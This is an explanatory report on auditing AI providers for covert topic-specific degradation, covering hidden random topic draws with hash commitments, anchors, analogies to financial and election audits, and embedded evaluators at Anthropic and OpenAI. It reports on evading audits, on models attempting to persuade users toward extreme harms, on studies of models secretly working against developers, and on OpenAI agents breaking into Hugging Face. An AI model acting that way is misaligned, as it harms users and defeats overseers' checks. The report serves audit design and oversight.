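A provider can exploit any of this only if it knows which topics have been used. Every provider can learn them from the auditor's reports if the auditor names them there, and otherwise a provider may still recognise the audit in its logs. If the auditor draws from the full list each round, knowing the used topics doesn't help the provider predict the next ones, because a topic tested in March has the same 5% chance of being tested in June as any other. Publishing past draws therefore does much less harm when used topics stay eligible.

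An auditor may retire topics without meaning to. By the eleventh round, it will have already tested about 20 of the 50 topics in a fresh draw, and a funder might see repeating them as a waste of money. If the auditor quietly swaps the repeats for new topics, the topics it has already tested become a safe list.

As a compromise, the auditor can reserve some tests for topics it has already used. If it spends 10 of its 50 tests on them from the second round onwards, it still covers all 1,000 topics in 25 rounds. But the pool of used topics keeps growing, so each one's chance of a repeat test falls from 20% in round 2 to about 1% near the end. If the penalty for degrading a topic is 25 times the gain, a 1% chance of a test is too low to deter the provider, though 5% would be enough.

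A topic reused in a later round also needs new questions. Otherwise the provider can search incoming requests for the old wording and answer only the matching ones at full quality.

### The rule for financial auditors

Accounting firms face the same difficulty with their clients that AI auditors face with providers. A firm may audit the same finance department every year, and the staff learn what it looks at.

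The IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the international standard on fraud in financial audits, requires accounting firms to build "an element of unpredictability" into which procedures they use, when they carry them out, and how far they take them. The reason it gives is that people who know the usual procedures may be better able to hide fraud. The standard applies to accounting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026.

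In the United States, PCAOB's *AS 2301* explicitly tells firms to vary their choice of procedures unpredictably "from year to year". They might check accounts that would normally look too small or too safe to test, pick items outside their usual range, or visit different branches. The rule used to be in the board's fraud standard, whose current version, *AS 2401*, still suggests counting cash by surprise and observing a company's inventory on unexpected dates or at unexpected locations.

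An AI auditor could follow most of these suggestions. It could test a few obscure topics that nobody would expect it to care about, move the test week, and change the style of its questions.

Both standards allow firms to keep parts of the audit the same. Under the international standard, firms normally presume that a company might misstate its revenue, and they test journal entries, the individual records that make up the accounts, in every audit. Clients know this, so only the rest of the audit is unpredictable.

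Under the American standard, a firm that wants to rely on one of its client's internal controls, such as a rule that two people must approve each payment, also needs some evidence from the current year, even if the control passed in earlier years. Past results can affect how much new evidence the firm needs. This requirement is a good argument for retesting used topics, especially since an AI provider can change quickly.

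These rules are based on professional judgement, not a measured effect. The international standard also lets each firm decide how unpredictable to be, so a firm could comply with small changes that wouldn't hinder a determined fraudster.

### Telling a changed model from changed topics

Rotation makes it harder to compare one round with the next. Suppose a model averages 80% on 50 topics in spring and 76% on 50 different topics in autumn. The model may have gotten worse, or the autumn topics may be harder. If topic scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier example of announced and hidden topics, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 2 points. An unchanged model would therefore show a gap of at least 4 points about once in 22 comparisons.

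The usual remedy is an anchor, a set of topics that the auditor keeps the same from round to round. School exam designers similarly repeat a few questions from the previous year to see whether the new exam is harder.

An anchor can be small. Suppose each topic has 400 questions, which graders mark right or wrong, and the model gets 80% of them right. Even if the model hasn't changed, its score on a topic will move between rounds because the questions and answers differ. The standard error of that movement is

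√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 400) ≈ 2.8 points

The standard error of the average change across 10 anchor topics is 2.8/√10, or about 0.9 points. Repeating ten topics therefore measures change more than twice as precisely as using two separate sets of 50. A drop of 4 points would be very hard to dismiss as chance, but the result applies only to those ten topics.

That limit matters because the anchor is the easiest part of the audit to game. Once the provider has worked out which ten topics keep returning, it can leave those at full quality and degrade others. The auditor would then see steady scores on the anchor and falling scores elsewhere, and might conclude that the new topics were harder when in fact the model had changed.

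Reserving tests for an anchor also weakens the rest of the audit. If the provider knows the anchor topics and degrades 20 others, using 10 of the 50 tests on the anchor lowers the auditor's chance of drawing at least one degraded topic from 64.5% to 56.5%.

The auditor could keep the anchor secret and publish only its average score, but readers then couldn't check which topics it contained. A better option may be to change the anchor too. Each round, the auditor could pick 10 of the previous round's 50 topics at random, just before testing. A provider that wanted to protect its anchor score would have to maintain full quality on all 50. However, errors accumulate over successive rounds. Comparing round 1 with round 11 takes ten links, each with an error of 0.9 points, for a total error of about 2.8 points.

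Even a changing anchor consists of topics that the provider has a special reason to treat well, so its score may overstate how well the model does on other topics. A reference model with downloaded weights can help show whether the new topics are harder than the old ones.

An auditor might instead fill the anchor with the most important topics, such as medical emergencies, and announce them. The provider would then have good reason to answer questions on those topics properly, which benefits users even if the provider only wants to pass the audit. But the results on those topics would be poor evidence of how the provider treats other topics.

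### New questions on the same subjects

AI benchmarks already change on a schedule, but mostly by replacing questions within the same subjects. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) describe a benchmark of about 1,000 questions in six public categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis. They planned to replace an average of one sixth of the questions each month, so that the whole set would turn over in about six months. They also planned to withhold each month's new questions for a month, so that some of the test would always be private.

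Because five sixths of the questions carry over, the ranking of the models hardly moved after the first two updates, with a correlation above 0.997 between one version and the next. Average scores fell by about 1.2% among models tested on every version. White and colleagues took this to mean that the benchmark was becoming harder, as expected when the curators replace the oldest and easiest tasks. Comparing a new model's score with an older model's score from an earlier version would therefore slightly underestimate the progress. Epoch AI notes on its *LiveBench* page that each release has a fixed set of tasks, which allows fair comparisons within that release.

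LiveMathematicianBench (2026) adds multiple-choice questions every month, based on recent research papers, and reports accuracy by month. All of them are about mathematics.

New questions guard against contamination, but like AILuminate's hidden questions, they do little against a provider that degrades its service only on certain subjects. A provider that sent every question about tax law to a cheaper model would probably get the same score on both benchmarks each month, because neither has tax law as a category. An audit for covert degradation therefore has to change its topics as well as its questions.

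### FAR.AI's retest on persuasion

Researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, tested models twice on public topics. Their results show that an improvement on a known list is hard to interpret.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things. The researchers used 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and extreme harms. The extreme harms category covered physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, child sexual abuse and torture. They instructed each model to argue for a statement in conversation with a simulated user who doubted it, and another model judged whether each message tried to persuade the user. On a sample of messages, the judge agreed with the majority of three human raters 84% of the time.

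GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 extreme topics, but it refused every time the researchers asked it directly for help with the same acts. Its safety training had evidently covered helping someone commit a crime much better than persuading someone to commit one. A model can therefore look safe on the requests its developer anticipated and fail on closely related ones.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues shared the results of *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They also published their prompts, example topics, and the code for running the test and generating more topics. In August 2025, they reported that the rate of persuasion attempts on extreme topics was already more than 50 percentage points lower for the latest version of Gemini 2.5 than for earlier versions.

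Six months later the team tested newer models from the three companies. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found very different results:

| Model | Attempts on extreme topics | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.1 | Near zero | Refused 15–20% of the time on conspiracies and undermining human control, up from about 0% |
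| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero | The same 15–20% range |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | Almost all | Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted 35% on the same topics |

The near-zero scores for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on this list fit two explanations. OpenAI and Anthropic may have taught their models to avoid talking people into serious harm on any subject. Or they may have trained the models on the published topics, or on similar ones, without preventing this behavior on other topics. Nobody has shown that either company trained on the list.

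The results for the other categories are inconclusive. Models refused conspiracy topics more often, which suggests that the change went beyond the extreme topics, but that category was public too. The increase was also small, perhaps because the companies think a model may reasonably argue for a conspiracy theory when a user asks it to.

New topics would be a better test. The researchers produced the extreme topics by asking a model without safeguards for 20 short descriptions in each of the five areas, then having it expand them into full statements. They could use the same method to write another 100 and keep them secret. If a model attempted persuasion on 2 of the old topics and 3 of the new ones, the fix would seem to extend beyond the published statements. If it attempted persuasion on 2 of the old topics and 20 of the new ones, the fix would look narrow, since a gap that large would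 arise by chance less than once in 5,000 tests.
Topics from outside the five areas would test whether the fix extended beyond those areas.

Google's result is easier to interpret. The company had seen the findings and, according to the researchers, had quickly started work on the problem, yet its next major model did worse. Google had months to prepare for these topics, so an unexpected test can't explain the decline. Repeating known topics therefore gives stronger evidence that a model has become worse than that it has improved.

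The reasoning setting also affected the scores. Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90% of the extreme topics at its low reasoning setting, which makes the model think less before it answers, and on about 25% at the high setting. Scores rose and fell between Gemini releases too, without a clear trend. To compare rounds, an auditor has to keep the settings constant as well as the anchor.

Suppose an auditor reports that a provider has covertly degraded answers about children's medicine, and in the next round, three months later, those answers are back to full quality. The provider may have stopped degrading its model, or it may have made an exception for the one topic in the report. The auditor should retest children's medicine with new questions, and also test neighbouring topics that it has never named, such as medicine for the elderly or drug interactions. If answers on those topics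 are still degraded, the provider has fixed only the topic named in the report.

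## Publishing the rules while hiding the draw

An auditor that draws new topics every round still has to convince outsiders that the draw was fair. They have to take its word for that if it draws in private, but a public draw would warn the provider which topics are coming. With cryptography, the auditor can hide the draw until the test is over, then let anyone check that a lottery produced it.

### Fingerprints and salts

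A hash function is a public formula that turns any computer file into a short fingerprint. A widely used one, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but even the smallest change to the file gives a very different one. For example, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work out a file from its fingerprint, or to find two files with the same fingerprint.

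To commit to a topic list, the auditor publishes a hash of it before the test. Once the auditor reveals the list, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash.

A provider could still try to guess the list by hashing every possible one. If the auditor draws 50 topics from 1,000, the number of possible draws is

C(1000, 50) ≈ 9.5 × 10⁸⁴ ≈ 2²⁸²

A computer that tried a trillion draws a second would need about 3 × 10⁶⁵ years to get through them.

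An auditor might publish a separate fingerprint for each of the 50 topics so that it can reveal them one at a time. The provider could then hash all 1,000 names on the public list in well under a second and see which 50 match.

The remedy is a salt, a long random value that the auditor adds to a topic's name before hashing it. A provider that suspects "children's medicine" then has to guess the salt as well, and a salt of 256 random bits has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Each topic needs its own salt, because otherwise the auditor would expose all 50 topics when it revealed the first. Even a single fingerprint of the whole list needs a salt if the draw is small, because an auditor that tests only two topics has just 499,500 possible lists.

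### The procedure step by step

1. The auditor publishes the eligible pool as a numbered list, each topic's chance of selection, and the program that will make the draw. It also says which public random number it will use, such as a dice roll at a stated time and place.
2. It generates a secret random value of 256 bits.
3. It publishes a commitment to the secret value, which is simply the value's fingerprint. From then on, it can't substitute another value without anyone noticing.
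4. On the announced date, people roll a ten-sided die 20 times in public and publish the digits.
5. The auditor's program joins the secret value to the 20 digits and hashes the result to get a seed. If all topics have equal chances, the program then hashes the seed together with each topic's number and picks the 50 topics with the lowest results.
6. The auditor tests those topics.
7. It publishes the secret value with its report. Anyone can check the value against the commitment, add the dice digits, run the program and get the same 50 topics.

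The draw needs both the auditor's secret value and the dice roll. If it used only the secret value, an auditor that wanted to help a provider that had degraded 20 topics could try values in private until one gave a draw that missed all 20, then commit to that value. Since 35.5% of draws miss all 20, this would take about three tries on average. The dice prevent this because they are rolled after the auditor commits. But if the draw used only the dice, the provider could run the published program a minute after the roll and get the list.

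The secret value has to be long. Some ordinary random number generators start from a 32-bit number, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the auditor's secret were that short, the provider could hash every one within minutes, find the one that matched the commitment, and calculate the draw.

The provider can also tell from the date of the dice roll that a test is coming. The auditor can test at any time in the following three months, but a longer wait gives an insider more time to leak the list. Before the roll there is no list to leak, and even someone who had stolen the secret value could not work out the topics.

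None of this disguises the auditor's account, so a provider that recognises it can still pass.

### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists and lawyers had already proposed these tools for automated decisions by governments. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) responded to calls for agencies to publish their software. They argued that publication can help people game the rules and can't show whether a lottery was honest. Someone who reads a lottery program can see that it picks winners at random, but not whether officials ran it once or ran it 100 times and kept the result they liked.

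They wanted to guarantee "procedural regularity", which requires an agency to settle its rule before it knows whom the rule will affect, and to apply the same rule to everyone. Others should be able to reproduce each decision, and no interested party should control the random numbers. Their main example was the US diversity visa lottery, which gives 50,000 immigrants a year the right to live in the country permanently.

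Draws can be rigged. A court convicted an employee of an American lottery association who had installed software on the computer that drew the numbers and used that software to buy winning tickets. Someone can also rig a physical draw by weighting the dice. The US standards agency publishes new random numbers every few minutes, but some people distrust them because one of its earlier standards had been secretly weakened by the National Security Agency.

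Kroll and colleagues therefore recommended mixing several sources of randomness, since the result stays unpredictable as long as at least one of them hasn't been rigged. An AI auditor could ask the provider to contribute a number before the dice roll. The provider couldn't steer the draw without knowing the secret value, and would find it harder to complain afterwards that the auditor had singled it out.

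### What the procedure leaves open

A fair lottery can only choose among the topics someone has put on the list. If the auditor makes medicine one topic in 1,000, a draw of 50 topics has a 5% chance of including it. If 40 of the 1,000 topics are medical, the chance of drawing at least one is about 88%. An auditor could therefore shield a provider by splitting film trivia into hundreds of topics and lumping medicine into one, and every later step would still pass verification.

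Kim (2017) raised a similar objection against Kroll and colleagues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*. The causes of bias often lie in society rather than in the code, so neither random draws nor constraints fixed in advance can guarantee a fair outcome. The best protection for an audit is either to have another body divide the topic universe or to publish it early enough for outsiders to object to the auditor's divisions.

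An auditor could also publish several commitments and reveal only one. If it made ten and knew which 20 topics the provider had degraded, it could calculate all ten draws after the dice roll. The chance that at least one draw would miss every degraded topic is almost 99%. So the auditor has to register one commitment per round in a single place agreed on beforehand. If it posts the commitment on an obscure web page instead, readers can't tell how many others it made.

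Refusing to reveal the secret value is a cruder version of the same trick. An auditor that disliked its draw could claim to have lost the value and start again. Doing this once would raise a corrupt auditor's chance of missing all 20 degraded topics from 35.5% to 58%. Kroll and colleagues noted that observers would then know something had gone wrong but not what, and that an authority might punish the refusal and assume the worst about the missing file. For an audit, that could mean treating an unrevealed round as void and listing it in every later report. The auditor could also leave a copy of the value with someone else.

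Finally, a fairly drawn topic can contain poor questions, such as 400 about colds. The auditor can't easily write its questions before the draw, because 400 questions on each of 1,000 topics would be 400,000. It can instead write them after the draw and publish a salted commitment to them before asking the first one. This proves that it didn't drop awkward questions after seeing the answers. People who know the subject still have to read the questions to judge whether they are good.

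### Election audits and public dice

Several American states already use public dice rolls to choose which ballots to check by hand. In a risk-limiting audit, officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count and keep adding ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. The "risk limit" is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. With a limit of 5%, a candidate who lost has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being confirmed as the winner.

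Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), the state publishes the risk limit at least 32 days before the election. On the tenth day after the election, each county finishes its count and uploads a file listing where it has stored every ballot. Counties whose machines can produce one also upload a record of how the machine read each ballot. Each file is accompanied by its hash. On the thirteenth day, members of the public roll a ten-sided die to make a 20-digit seed. A public program based on SHA-256 turns the seed into a list of ballots to audit, which the state publishes the same night.

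People from different parties then fetch the paper ballots and compare them with the machine's record. If the evidence doesn't meet the risk limit, the state draws more ballots, and in the extreme case the county counts every ballot by hand.

Colorado has done this at every statewide election since November 2017. Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) reports that the audits have never found a discrepancy caused by a voting system malfunction. Radcliffe's *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (2026) reports that Texas began its first mandatory statewide audit of this kind in November 2026, and that Texas officials said 16 states already used the method. Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026) describes a dice roll that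 the state livestreamed the same month. State employees rolled the dice, so viewers had to trust them a little more than in Colorado.

Georgia's audit of its May 2026 primaries came closest to the procedure for topics. *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (Homan, 2026) describes twenty people each rolling a die at the secretary of state's office on May 28. The same day, the secretary of state posted a hash of the machine totals for every batch of ballots. Counties then counted 706 batches by hand and found over 99% agreement with the machines. *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (Georgia Secretary of State, 2026) links to the totals, so anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the posted hash.

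Even a well-run public draw can be hard to check. The Carter Center, a nonprofit that observes elections, sent 40 people to watch Georgia's 2022 audit. It found the counting open and orderly, but the state's published list of batches didn't include their counties, so outsiders couldn't easily confirm that a county had pulled the batches the program picked. For another audit, the Georgia Secretary of State's *Audit Information* page offers files that include a guide matching each one to its county.

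The observers' more serious concern was that counties had prepared their lists of ballots from the voting machines' data. If a machine's records left out a box of ballots, a list copied from those records would leave it out too, and no dice roll could select it. An auditor that let a provider supply the list of topics to draw from would have the same problem.

### Collecting the answers before rolling the dice

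An AI auditor normally needs a secret value because the provider can still change how it will answer the questions. Election officials don't need one, because the votes are already in sealed boxes when they roll the dice.

An auditor could copy the elections more closely by collecting answers on all 1,000 topics first. It would publish a fingerprint of all the answers, roll dice in public to choose 50 topics, and grade only those. The provider would learn the draw too late to change its answers. The auditor would have no secret to lose or refuse to reveal, and if the 50 topics gave a doubtful result, it could roll again and grade more of the stored answers, much as Colorado adds ballots.

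This saves on grading, which is often the most expensive part when doctors or lawyers have to do it. But the auditor would still have to write and send 400,000 questions, and that many requests are harder to disguise as ordinary use. In a smaller audit, the auditor could collect answers on 200 topics and grade 50, but would then need to draw the 200 secretly, which again requires committing to a hidden value.

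### Showing the list to a few people

An auditor can draw topics correctly and still raise false alarms. A second auditor who tests the same topics in confidence can expose many of them. Suppose each auditor has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a topic on which the model is honest. If their errors are independent, both will flag the same honest topic only 0.25% of the time. Across 50 such topics, one auditor alone would average 2.5 false alarms per audit, while two auditors would agree on a false alarm about once every eight audits.

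Requiring both auditors to agree will miss some cases. If each recognises real degradation 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both will recognise it only 64% of the time, although at least one will in 96% of cases. It would be reasonable to publish findings that both auditors made and investigate the rest. The errors won't be independent if the auditors share questions or graders, so the second auditor should write some questions of its own. It should also publish a commitment to its results before it sees the first auditor's, because otherwise it might adjust doubtful grades to agree.

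A regulator can also hold the secret value in escrow, keeping it sealed until an agreed event. The commitment already proves that the value hasn't changed, and escrow ensures that somebody can reveal it if the auditor won't. To limit leaks, the auditor can give the regulator an encrypted copy and leave the key with someone else, so that neither can read the value alone. The agreement should also set a release date, because a regulator's promise to release a list "when appropriate" may not be reliable. The US government, for example, refused to publish even the framework for its own model tests.

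An auditor can safely publish the topics and the secret value as soon as the test is over, provided that used topics can be drawn again. It has more reason to delay publishing the questions, since it may want to reuse some of them. Because outsiders can't easily tell an open-ended delay from a refusal, the auditor can announce a deadline, such as one year, which protects its next few rounds and still gives outsiders something to check.

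An auditor may occasionally need to hide one topic permanently, perhaps because naming it would point attackers to a weakness. But publishing the secret value would reveal all 50 topics. The auditor could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, another tool that Kroll and colleagues recommended, to prove to anyone that a hidden file has a certain property without showing them the file. In principle, the auditor could publish the other 49 topics and prove that the hidden one came from the committed draw. A simpler option is to let a second auditor see the secret value and confirm the draw, but readers would then have to trust the second auditor.

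### Evaluators inside the company

AI companies have recently begun to offer another form of confidential access by letting outside evaluators work within the company. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six have access to company hardware, office space and internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

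The publication terms give METR considerable freedom. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it can't veto METR's reports on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories that the agreement defines in advance. METR may comment publicly on these redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

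Less than four months earlier, METR had worked under much tighter terms at OpenAI. METR (2026) noted at the top of its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement on November 16, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors". The terms differ by assessor, and thezvi quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares four of the agreements at the two companies.

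| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to that of internal risk teams | No veto; redactions in defined categories, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | A narrow review | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
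| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, data and staff | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest recent training run, a narrower job than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of its findings.

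Critics compared these terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, as objecting that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

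Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves individual team members. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's criticism is about terms that OpenAI and its assessors published themselves.

Auditors can be as short of time as they are of access. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had earlier investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. They had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

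### What these evaluators could do about covert degradation

None of the announced tasks is to check whether customers get worse answers on some subjects. Apollo will look for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions, but a covertly degraded model does what its developer intended.

An embedded evaluator could still be very useful for this purpose, because they might be able to read the rules for routing requests. Anthropic said in its announcement, as reported by Infobae, that sufficient access should include how safeguards work. An evaluator with that access could have found Fable's silent safeguard without drawing any topics, although the ban on customer data might have kept them from seeing whom it affected.

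An embedded evaluator would have trouble keeping a topic test secret. METR's team uses Anthropic's computers, so Anthropic could presumably see any list they stored there. An outside auditor could run the hidden draw and, after revealing it, ask the embedded team to check the provider's records for the audit's own accounts. Those records would show whether the provider had recognised the auditor and treated its requests differently, which the auditor can't tell from the answers.

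### Accountability or one more party to trust

A sceptical reader can check a draw with a computer and the published files, but relying on an embedded evaluator means trusting that it is honest and competent and that the company showed it the right things. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. It also compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. Banks don't choose their examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, which gives an evaluator that wants another invitation some reason to be agreeable.

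In March 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report and examined five passages that Anthropic had removed (METR, 2026). Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property, and METR pointed out that one of the four contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. METR thought that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. Readers who trust METR learned that Anthropic probably wasn't hiding anything important, but other readers learned only that five passages were missing and how they were labelled.

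That is still more than they would have had from Anthropic alone, and METR's right to complain makes it more valuable. If METR can call a redaction unjustified and doesn't, its silence is some evidence that the redaction was reasonable. Apollo has a similar right. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

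The right is only as useful as the evaluator's chance of learning about a problem. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the new structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants hidden. According to thezvi, OpenAI had ostensibly fired them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now hesitate to volunteer information to an assessor.

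Readers learn the least from an evaluator that needs permission to publish. If SecureBio releases a favourable review, readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one. If it releases nothing, they can't tell whether it found nothing, hasn't finished, or was refused permission.
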